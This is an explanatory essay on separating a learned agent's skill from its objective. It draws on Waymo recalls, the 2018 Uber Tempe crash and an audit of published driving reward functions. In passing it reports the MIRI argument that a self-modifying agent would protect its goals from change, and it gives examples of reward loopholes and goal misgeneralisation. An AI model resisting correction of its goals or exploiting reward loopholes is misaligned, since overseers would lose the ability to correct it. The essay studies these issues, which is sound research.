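# Making a learned agent capable and specifying what it should aim at: evidence from autonomous driving

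## Two problems: driving well and having the right aim

An autonomous vehicle is a car driven by software. Engineers now train much of that software by showing a neural network recorded human driving or letting it practise in simulation, and it acquires skills that nobody programmed explicitly. Computer scientists call such a system a learned agent, where an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A learned agent can fail because it lacks skill or because it pursues the wrong aim. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people want, have mostly treated these as separate problems, and some of them expect the aim to be the harder one. Driving offers unusually good evidence on this question because the failures happen in public and companies have to report many of them.

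Suppose two cars drive into a freeway lane that a road crew has closed. They look the same to a road worker watching from the shoulder, but they enter the lane for different reasons. The first car's cameras pick up the cones, but its software does not recognise them as a closure. The second car recognises the closure and enters anyway, because the objective its engineers gave it rewards a quick arrival and has no term for closed lanes.

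Both cars have rough counterparts on American roads. In the summer of 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix that April in which Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into work zones. An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a different fault. On faster roads, a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, and slow down without stopping. This does not prove that the car's aim was wrong, since it may have underestimated the water.

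### How an agent chooses

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and in current self-driving cars it is usually a trained network. Engineers who train a policy by trial and error write a reward function, a formula that scores each step of behaviour. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the total score. A world model is the agent's internal representation of its surroundings and how they change, including in response to its own actions. For example, a car edging into a merge has to predict whether the driver behind will make room. A planner uses the world model to compare possible actions and pick one.

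Behind these terms lies a division of labour that Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model of AI. People define the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces the underlying idea of rational action back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The modern version is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines in a form equivalent to this:

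EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is what that outcome is worth. The agent should choose the action with the highest total over all possible outcomes. In a car, P comes from the world model and U from the objective. A trained network doesn't have to compute anything like this sum, but the formula shows where errors can enter. The probabilities or the utilities can be wrong. Even if both are right, the planner can fail, for instance by never considering the exit ramp. Capability, meaning how well an agent can bring about the outcomes it aims at, covers the probabilities and the planner. Value specification, the problem of conveying what the agent should aim at, covers the utilities.

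Suppose a car detects cones ahead that close either its own lane or only the next one. Given the evidence, the probability that its own lane is closed is 0.3. The car can continue or take the exit. Its designers value an on-time arrival at 10, a late arrival via the exit at 4, and driving into a live work zone at −40. Taking the exit is worth 4 whichever lane is closed. Continuing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5, so the car takes the exit.

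Suppose we damage only the world model, so that the car estimates the probability of a closure as 0.03. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−40) = 8.5, and the car drives into the work zone.

The utilities can also be wrong while the probability is correct at 0.3. If the engineers scored trips by arrival time alone, driving through the work zone would count as a somewhat slow trip worth 5, and continuing would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. The action and score are the same as with the first fault, so even an engineer who logged the planner's final numbers could not tell the two faults apart.

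Better evidence corrects only one of the two cars. Suppose each car clearly sees a sign that closes its lane, so the probability goes to 1. The car that had underestimated the danger now leaves. The car with the bad objective still compares 5 with 4 and drives in, because seeing better doesn't change the wrong number in its objective.

The error in the objective can be subtler. Even if the engineers correctly rank the work zone as the worst of the three outcomes by scoring it at 0, keeping on still comes to 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same point with an umbrella. Given a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella beats leaving it by 5 to 4 on one set of utilities and loses by 4 to 4.4 on another, although both sets rank the outcomes the same way. A designer therefore has to get the sizes of the utilities right as well as their order, and people have not agreed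 on how to weigh a few minutes' delay against a small chance of hitting a road worker.

### Why alignment theory lists the problems separately

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of very capable AI, made an early and explicit version of the split in its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda lists "Realistic World-Models" as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents. It covers "Value Specification" in a separate section, because an agent that reliably pursues its goals does good only if the goals are good.

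Soares and Fallenstein separate the two problems mainly because understanding an intention does not supply the motive to follow it. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. A machine might likewise work out exactly what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually built into it. Soares and Fallenstein also see an asymmetry in how the two kinds of error get corrected. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to improve its own vision, since seeing better helps with most things, but by default it has a reason to protect its current goals from change. This argument concerns systems that can redesign themselves. A robotaxi cannot, and its engineers can correct its priorities as readily as its perception. The asymmetry therefore matters much less for autonomous driving than for the systems MIRI had in mind.

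The agenda does not treat the two problems as fully independent, either. It describes a difficulty called ontology identification, which arises because a goal refers to things in the world that the agent has to find in its own world model. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that should produce diamond. Its designers define diamond by its atomic structure, but the agent's model of physics may not contain atoms in that form. Similarly, a penalty for entering closed lanes does nothing in a car whose world model has no category for a closed lane, so a designer can write the right objective and still have it fail because the car lacks a concept it depends on.

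MIRI's later agenda for machine-learning systems still named the choice of objective function as one of two major technical obstacles. Language models describe human values well, but researchers now dispute whether they have solved that problem.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, divides the subject differently, calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant sincerely believes the operator prefers apples. The definition therefore treats as a matter of skill some of what MIRI treated as a matter of values. For example, a robotaxi might take a slower road because it has wrongly inferred that its passenger dislikes freeways. It has made a mistake about values, but it is aligned by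 Christiano's definition.

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Under this definition, anyone who calls a system misaligned has to show that it could have done what it did not do, which is hard to show. Leike's example is a customer service agent who does not answer a question. The caller cannot tell whether the agent doesn't know the answer or has been told not to give it. For the car at the cones, an investigator would have to show that it could have recognised the closure and left.

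### The repair test

Christiano also warns against assuming that a trained system aims at whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not aim to maximise it. Failures of a learned agent therefore have at least three sources.

The agent may lack skill, as when it does not recognise the cones. The stated objective may be wrong, as when the engineers reward speed and forget closures, which is called misspecification. Or the engineers may state the objective correctly, but the network learns something else that earns the same reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. For example, suppose the reward correctly penalises entering closed lanes, but every closed lane in the simulator has machinery in it. A network that learns only to steer around machinery then earns just as much reward as one that learns to avoid closed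 lanes. On a real freeway at night, it drives competently into a closed lane that is empty. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this problem with the example of an agent that is trained on scenes labelled "good" because they show happy humans, and then builds animatronic figures that mimic happiness.

For any particular failure, it helps to apply the repair test, which means asking whether fixing only the world model, or only the objective, would have prevented it. The cones example shows the range of possible answers. In the table, the correct estimate is 0.3 and the correct score for entering the work zone is −40. Leaving is always worth 4, so the car continues whenever the value of continuing exceeds 4.

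| Car's estimate that its lane is closed | Car's score for entering the work zone | Value of keeping on | With only the estimate repaired | With only the score repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (wrong) | −40 | 8.5 | −5 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 5 (wrong) | 8.5 | 8.5 | −5 |
| 0.03 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 9.85 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.15 (wrong) | −20 (wrong) | 5.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If one fault makes a car drive into the work zone, engineers need to repair that fault. If the car has two large faults, each enough to cause the failure, it will keep driving into the work zone until they fix both, and anyone who fixed only the perception and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that perception had been fine. If two mild faults cause the failure only in combination, repairing either one is enough, and there is no good answer to which part "really" failed.

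A repair has to restore the right value, because a wrong value can sometimes correct the behaviour too. An engineer could make the car that estimates 0.03 leave the freeway by raising the penalty from −40 to −200, which lowers the expected value of keeping on to 3.7. But this would make a correct objective wrong, and the car would then leave the freeway for any cone with a 3 percent chance of closing its lane. Goal misgeneralisation also needs separate handling, because the reward is already correct and rewriting it would not fix the problem. Engineers instead need to repair the goal the network learned, mainly by training it differently.

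Waymo's freeway recall shows that the repair test is hard to apply in practice. The answer looks simple for the Phoenix incidents, since the NHTSA filing says the cars did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. The filing attributes this to the software wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other dangers over the work zone "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." The repair test is supposed to determine whether one or both of these causes were responsible, but Waymo improved recognition and changed the priorities in the same update, so the cars' later behaviour cannot show which change mattered. Nor did the update end the problem, as three Waymo cars entered another closure on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).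 Identifying the cause is even harder for outsiders, because they can observe only behaviour, and there is a proof that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goals.

### Where a driving system keeps its objective

Applying the test directly requires access to the parts, and how far the parts exist depends on how engineers built the car. In the classical design, which *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) examines module by module, sensors feed a perception module that labels vehicles, people and signs, while another module locates the car on a map. A prediction module estimates where everyone will go, a planner chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers write the objective into the planner as rules, constraints and penalties, where an investigator can read it. An end-to-end system replaces most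 of this chain with one learned mapping from sensor data to a path or to the controls. Training adjusts the whole mapping in response to errors in the final output, so perception and priorities develop together. The objective shapes the system during training, through a reward or recorded human driving, and leaves a set of numerical weights, none of which is labelled as the penalty for entering a closed lane.

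If the network learned by imitation, its engineers may never have written such a cost. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the absence of reward engineering among imitation's advantages. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a similar reason for dropping the company's modular software. He said that "codifying human values was really difficult," according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

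Few current systems are at either extreme. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that many end-to-end designs keep recognisable internal structure, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects, and train all of it to improve the final driving behaviour. They also point out that modular designs have their own problem with objectives, because engineers may tune a perception module to a detection score that has little to do with driving well.

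Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict traffic and propose a path. Engineers can inspect the objects, which gives them a partial view of the world model. Part of the objective lies in the rewards and penalties that the driving network receives in simulation, and part lies in a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An investigator could look up a traffic law in that layer, but would have no comparable way to look up how the network weighs a closed lane against a truck drifting in from the side, because the network learned this in training.

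Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve, who argued for a single learned driver, acknowledged both problems. One unsolved challenge on their list is telling whether a car ran a red light because it linked the light to the wrong lane or because it never saw the light in bad weather. Both are failures of skill, and even these are hard to tell apart inside one network. The list also includes "driving reward", which they described in 2021 as largely unexplored. They argued that imitation may not carry a car much beyond human performance and offers no guidance once the rules change. If automated traffic one day allows cars to follow each other more closely than people safely can, there will be no human drivers to copy, and someone will have to state what the cars should aim at.

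## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's software had separate stages for perception, prediction and braking, so investigators could examine each one, which is much harder to do with an end-to-end network.

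The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the car's speed, how its software classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her over the last six seconds before the crash. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and computers. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car was driving at about the 45 mph limit in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the median on the car's left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

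### The last six seconds

Radar picked her up first. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then supplied all the later classifications.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
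| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
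| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency because it was going to turn right at the next intersection, not because of Herzberg.

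### Why the software did not expect her to cross

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new, with only one recorded position and therefore no direction of travel. Objects in the unknown class had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

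Herzberg was walking steadily to the right, but each time the software gave her a new label, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assigned her the goal of travelling along the left lane, parallel to the car, as vehicles and bicycles there normally do. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, and 4.4 seconds passed between the first detection and the first prediction of a collision. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco later showed a similar weakness when it behaved as if a pedestrian its sensors had lost was no longer there.

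Even classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the investigators' technical account of the software, explains that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still work out from their speed and direction that they were crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

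The people who built and tested the car knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of a block. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the car's world model did not account for such pedestrians, and Uber tested the car at 45 mph without fixing this.

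### The price of a false alarm

The software had correctly predicted a collision by 1.2 seconds before impact. Its response followed from choices Uber's engineers had made in advance.

Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alarm sounded when the second began. If the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits after that second, the software braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It never braked hard just to soften an impact. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake about 30 percent harder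 on that road than the software allowed.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make an extreme manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, since other drivers had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous eighteen months. The NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed hard braking. Other carmakers have faced the same problem. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the design of autonomous vehicles, recounts Tesla's explanation that, in one crash, the car's radar had filtered out a truck as an overhead road sign to prevent false braking.

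A little algebra shows what such a design commits its makers to. Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is real, H the harm of not braking for a real one, and F the cost of braking hard for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

If only one alarm in ten is real, the car should still brake whenever a missed hazard is more than nine times as bad as a needless stop. Almost anyone would put a pedestrian's life far above nine needless stops, so on these terms the delay looks indefensible. But Uber was also counting on the operator. If the operator catches a share q of the real hazards, the car should brake when

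p × (1 − q) × H > (1 − p) × F

Suppose a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and one alarm in ten is real. Waiting is then better than braking only if the operator catches more than 99.1 percent of real hazards. These numbers are invented, but every braking rule implies some combination of them. Uber's engineers wrote their rule in seconds and metres per second squared, and in doing so they decided how much weight to give a missed pedestrian relative to a needless stop. A crash penalty in a reward function sets a similar weight.

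In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) describe a more general version of this choice. An autonomous car needs time to reconcile readings from its many sensors, so engineers must decide how accurate its picture should be before it acts, even though waiting for more certainty is itself a risk. Cooper and Levy argue that this technical setting balances social values such as safety and efficiency, and that regulators should be able to inspect it. Action suppression is an unusually clear example because it delayed braking for one second to gain more certainty.

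The rule against braking to soften an impact is harder to defend than the delay. By the time the rule applied, the software had checked the hazard for a second and still predicted a collision, so a false alarm had become less likely. Braking also reduces the harm even if the car cannot stop in time. Uber might have argued that hazards detected too late to avoid are often false detections, but the NTSB records only the general concern about false alarms.

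### Repairing one link at a time

Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian from the first lidar detection, and keeping that label, would probably have prevented the crash. The software would then also have kept the history of her movement and could have used it to predict that she would cross. Adding jaywalking to the list of possible goals would not have helped by itself, because the software would have assigned that goal only to pedestrians, and it never classified her as one. Keeping her history through each change of label is a less certain fix. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a short history but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because of the goal it had assigned her. A longer record of sideways movement might have outweighed that goal.

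By contrast, no single change to the braking rules would have been enough. Without the delay, the car would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it would only have sounded its alarm and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to soften an impact, the brakes would have come on with 0.2 seconds left. Even dropping both rules would have achieved little if the braking limits had stayed the same, since braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds.

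Changing all the braking rules together might well have saved Herzberg. The best evidence comes from tests of Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, this would have slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's software recognised the emergency 0.2 seconds later than Volvo's would have, so these results only suggest what Uber's software could have done with better rules.

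They are more direct evidence about a different repair, leaving Volvo's system on. Uber's reasons for switching it off were partly technical. In the final report, Uber and Volvo explain that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Fortune (2018), citing NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber also wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which is again a concern about needless braking. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so it could have removed the technical obstacles earlier.

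The last factor in the crash was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided her or hit her at a lower speed.

Any one of several repairs would probably have been enough, some to the car's skill and others to its aim. The braking rules would not have mattered that night if the car's perception had been better, but better rules might also have made up for the poor perception.

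### What the Board found and what Uber changed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing were also listed as contributing factors. The perception errors and the braking rules appear only among the detailed findings. The NTSB expected a system still in development to fail, and judged Uber mainly on its safeguards for such failures.

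Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which it said let it run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Cameras in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use.

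Marc Green, who writes on human factors in road accidents, objects to the NTSB's ranking of causes. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that anyone who has watched a car complete the same route more than 70 times will inevitably lose vigilance, so it makes little sense to name the operator as the probable cause and the company as a mere contributor. The NTSB's own analysis supports much of this. It found that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as the automation fails less often. The NTSB still had grounds for naming the operator, because streaming a show was a deliberate breach of the rules, not just a lapse of attention.

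Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed action suppression, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. It left Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department.

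Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This shows that better perception and prediction would have been enough, because at that distance the car would not have needed emergency braking. It does not show which improvement mattered, because Uber, like Waymo with its freeway update, had made many changes at once.

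### Lack of skill or a misjudged trade-off

Many later accounts treat the crash mainly as a failure of competence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI agents, describes a breakdown between perception and action, made worse by weak oversight. Uber's simulation is good evidence for this view. For more than four seconds the car did not correctly predict the person's path, and no change to its priorities would have made it brake for someone it predicted would stay out of its way.

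But this account leaves out the last 1.2 seconds, when the prediction was right and the car still held back its braking. It also leaves out that Uber wrote the braking rules because it knew its perception system was unreliable. How a designer handles known unreliability depends on which mistakes the designer minds more. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an analysis of the organisation that found pressure to deliver a working product and technical constraints that put normal performance ahead of safety. That fits a company that gave too much weight to avoiding needless stops.

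A third possibility is that Uber's engineers may have valued a pedestrian's life as highly as anyone would but overestimated q, the share of hazards that an operator would catch. The factual error would then be in the engineers' beliefs rather than the car's model of the world. Too low a value for H and too high a value for q produce the same braking rule, so the rule alone can't show which mistake Uber made. Uber had access to evidence before the crash that operators were breaking the phone rule, which makes an honest overestimate less excusable but does not rule it out.

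The competence account is therefore incomplete, though a car with good perception would rarely have reached the point where the braking rules mattered. Uber's later experience shows how closely the two problems are connected. After Uber improved the software and removed the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph, although it had not shown the same at 45 mph. A car that can reliably tell a person from a false detection has much less need for an exact rule about how many needless stops to accept to save a life. Uber's car could not do this reliably in 2018, so much depended on the trade-off its engineers had chosen.

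## Nineteen published reward functions for driving

Uber's engineers set the trade-off between missed pedestrians and needless stops indirectly, through a delay and some braking limits. Researchers who use reinforcement learning, which trains a car's policy by trial and error, have to write such trade-offs down as numbers. A published reward function is therefore an unusually explicit statement of what a car should aim at, and outsiders can check it without access to the car.

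The fullest check of this kind is *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023). The five researchers, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, examined 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. The sample included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for closer study and asked the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, the conditions that end a drive, the length of a time step and the discount applied to later rewards.

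### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for faults in a reward function. A designer can run most of them before training, but the check for loopholes starts with how trained policies behave.

| Check | Fault to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for behaviour thought to help, with no guarantee that they do no harm | Shaping clearly present in 13 of 19 |
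| Preference order | A higher score for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A trained policy earns reward through unwanted behaviour | One clear case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | No term for something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
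| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy looks good | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the publication | 9 of 10 |

They treat failing any of the first five as a flaw in the reward and failing any of the others as a warning. Their 2021 preprint counted missing attributes among the warnings. The judgement on missing attributes is the most subjective in the table, because nobody has agreed on a full list. Their list includes progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside. If a reward has a term for progress and none for the passengers, a policy can increase its reward by throwing them about to save a second.

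### Points for good habits

A policy that starts out acting at random may never reach its destination, in which case a reward given only on arrival would teach it nothing. Designers therefore add points along the way for behaviour they expect to help. This is called reward shaping. The behaviours rewarded in the 13 papers included keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight, overtaking and staying far from other vehicles. One paper penalised every lane change.

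All of these are usually good habits, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Jaritz and colleagues noticed this kind of problem when they trained a car for a racing game. Their reward fell as the car strayed from the middle of the track, and the car stayed in the middle even where another racing line was better.

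Any reward with several terms may involve such sacrifices. A fuel term, for example, discourages hard acceleration, which sometimes avoids a crash. But Knox and colleagues argue that people do want to save fuel, so a policy that gives up a little of something else for it may be doing what they want, provided the weights are right. Nobody wants a car to be in the middle of its lane for its own sake, so a policy that gives up safety to stay there gains nothing that anyone values.

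Researchers have known since the 1990s how to add shaping rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the method requires a designer to write the true reward separately first. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward. Readers of those eight papers cannot tell which terms describe what the designers wanted and which were there to help the policy learn.

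### A crash compared with a parked car

Knox and colleagues tested how the reward functions rank two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They estimated the total reward for each, and for a completed trip, under nine of the ten reward functions. The tenth came from a task in which collisions seemed impossible.

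| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving, after imitation training | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
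| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crash in the crowd, their appendix prints −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure fits the rest of their calculation.)

In the first seven rows, the crash scores higher than staying parked. The racing game can be set aside, as Knox and colleagues say, because nobody expects road safety from it. The other six were meant for driving on roads. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, gave one point per metre of progress and took away 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecked the car. A wreck therefore lowered the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The reward in the second row took away 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but it also gave the car points equal to its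 speed in km/h ten times a second, so at 60 km/h the car made up for the collision in a fifth of a second.

The totals depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. Discounting would usually make the result worse, because the agent earns rewards for progress before it receives the penalty for a crash. With a typical discount of 1 percent per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for about 5 percent of its full penalty.

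### From scores to kilometres per collision

A reward can rank all three drives correctly and still make reckless driving worthwhile if the sizes of the scores are wrong. Let G be the total reward for a drive, and suppose a car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. For some value of p, setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

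Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This is the indifference point. A car that is more likely than this to arrive safely scores better on average by driving. To turn p into a distance, note that the car completes p / (1 − p) trips for every crash, and covers half a route on the trip that ends in one. If the route is L kilometres long, then

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

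Suppose completing a 1 km trip earns 10 points, crashing earns −90, and staying parked earns 0. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking score equally when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.9. At that point the car completes nine trips per crash, or 9.5 km per collision if crashes happen halfway through a trip on average. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 10 km therefore scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

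The two rewards that ranked the crash last come out lower still. For the crowd, p is 0.962 and the distance is 1.02 km, and for the intersection they are 0.835 and 0.11 km. The distances are rough because both routes are short, at roughly 40 and 20 metres, and Knox and colleagues had to estimate their lengths. Even without the distances, the probabilities are bad, because driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about 1 in 26 trips through the crowd, or 1 in 6 across the intersection.

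Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. Under the stricter of the two rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager would still score better by driving than by staying parked. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as the drunk teenager would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked. The comparison is slightly unfair because police never hear of many minor bumps that a simulator would count, but this can hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

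It is easy to work out what a stricter reward would look like. In the example, suppose the car earns its 10 points evenly along the route. It has 5 points when it crashes, so the penalty for the crash itself must be 95, which is what the car earns in 9.5 km. The same relation holds whenever staying parked scores 0:

crash penalty = reward per km × km per collision

At the indifference point, a car loses in one crash what it has earned since the last one. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can match that crash rate needs a penalty of 8 million points, against 10 points for a trip. The paper also cites 24,800 km per crash for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which would lower the penalty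 to 248,000 points, so someone still has to choose which standard to use.

### Why a large penalty can teach a car to stay parked

Researchers could reply that these rewards were only training aids. The cars drove in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and a realistic penalty for crashing might have stopped them from learning at all.

A beginner that crashes every 100 metres earns 1 point between crashes, so driving raises its reward only if the crash penalty is below 1. With a penalty of 8 million, any change that makes the policy more likely to move lowers its expected reward, and it quickly learns to stand still. A car that stands still gains no experience of driving, so it never drives well enough for moving to raise its reward. Staying parked is the best option for a car that drives this badly, so nothing is wrong with its objective at this point.

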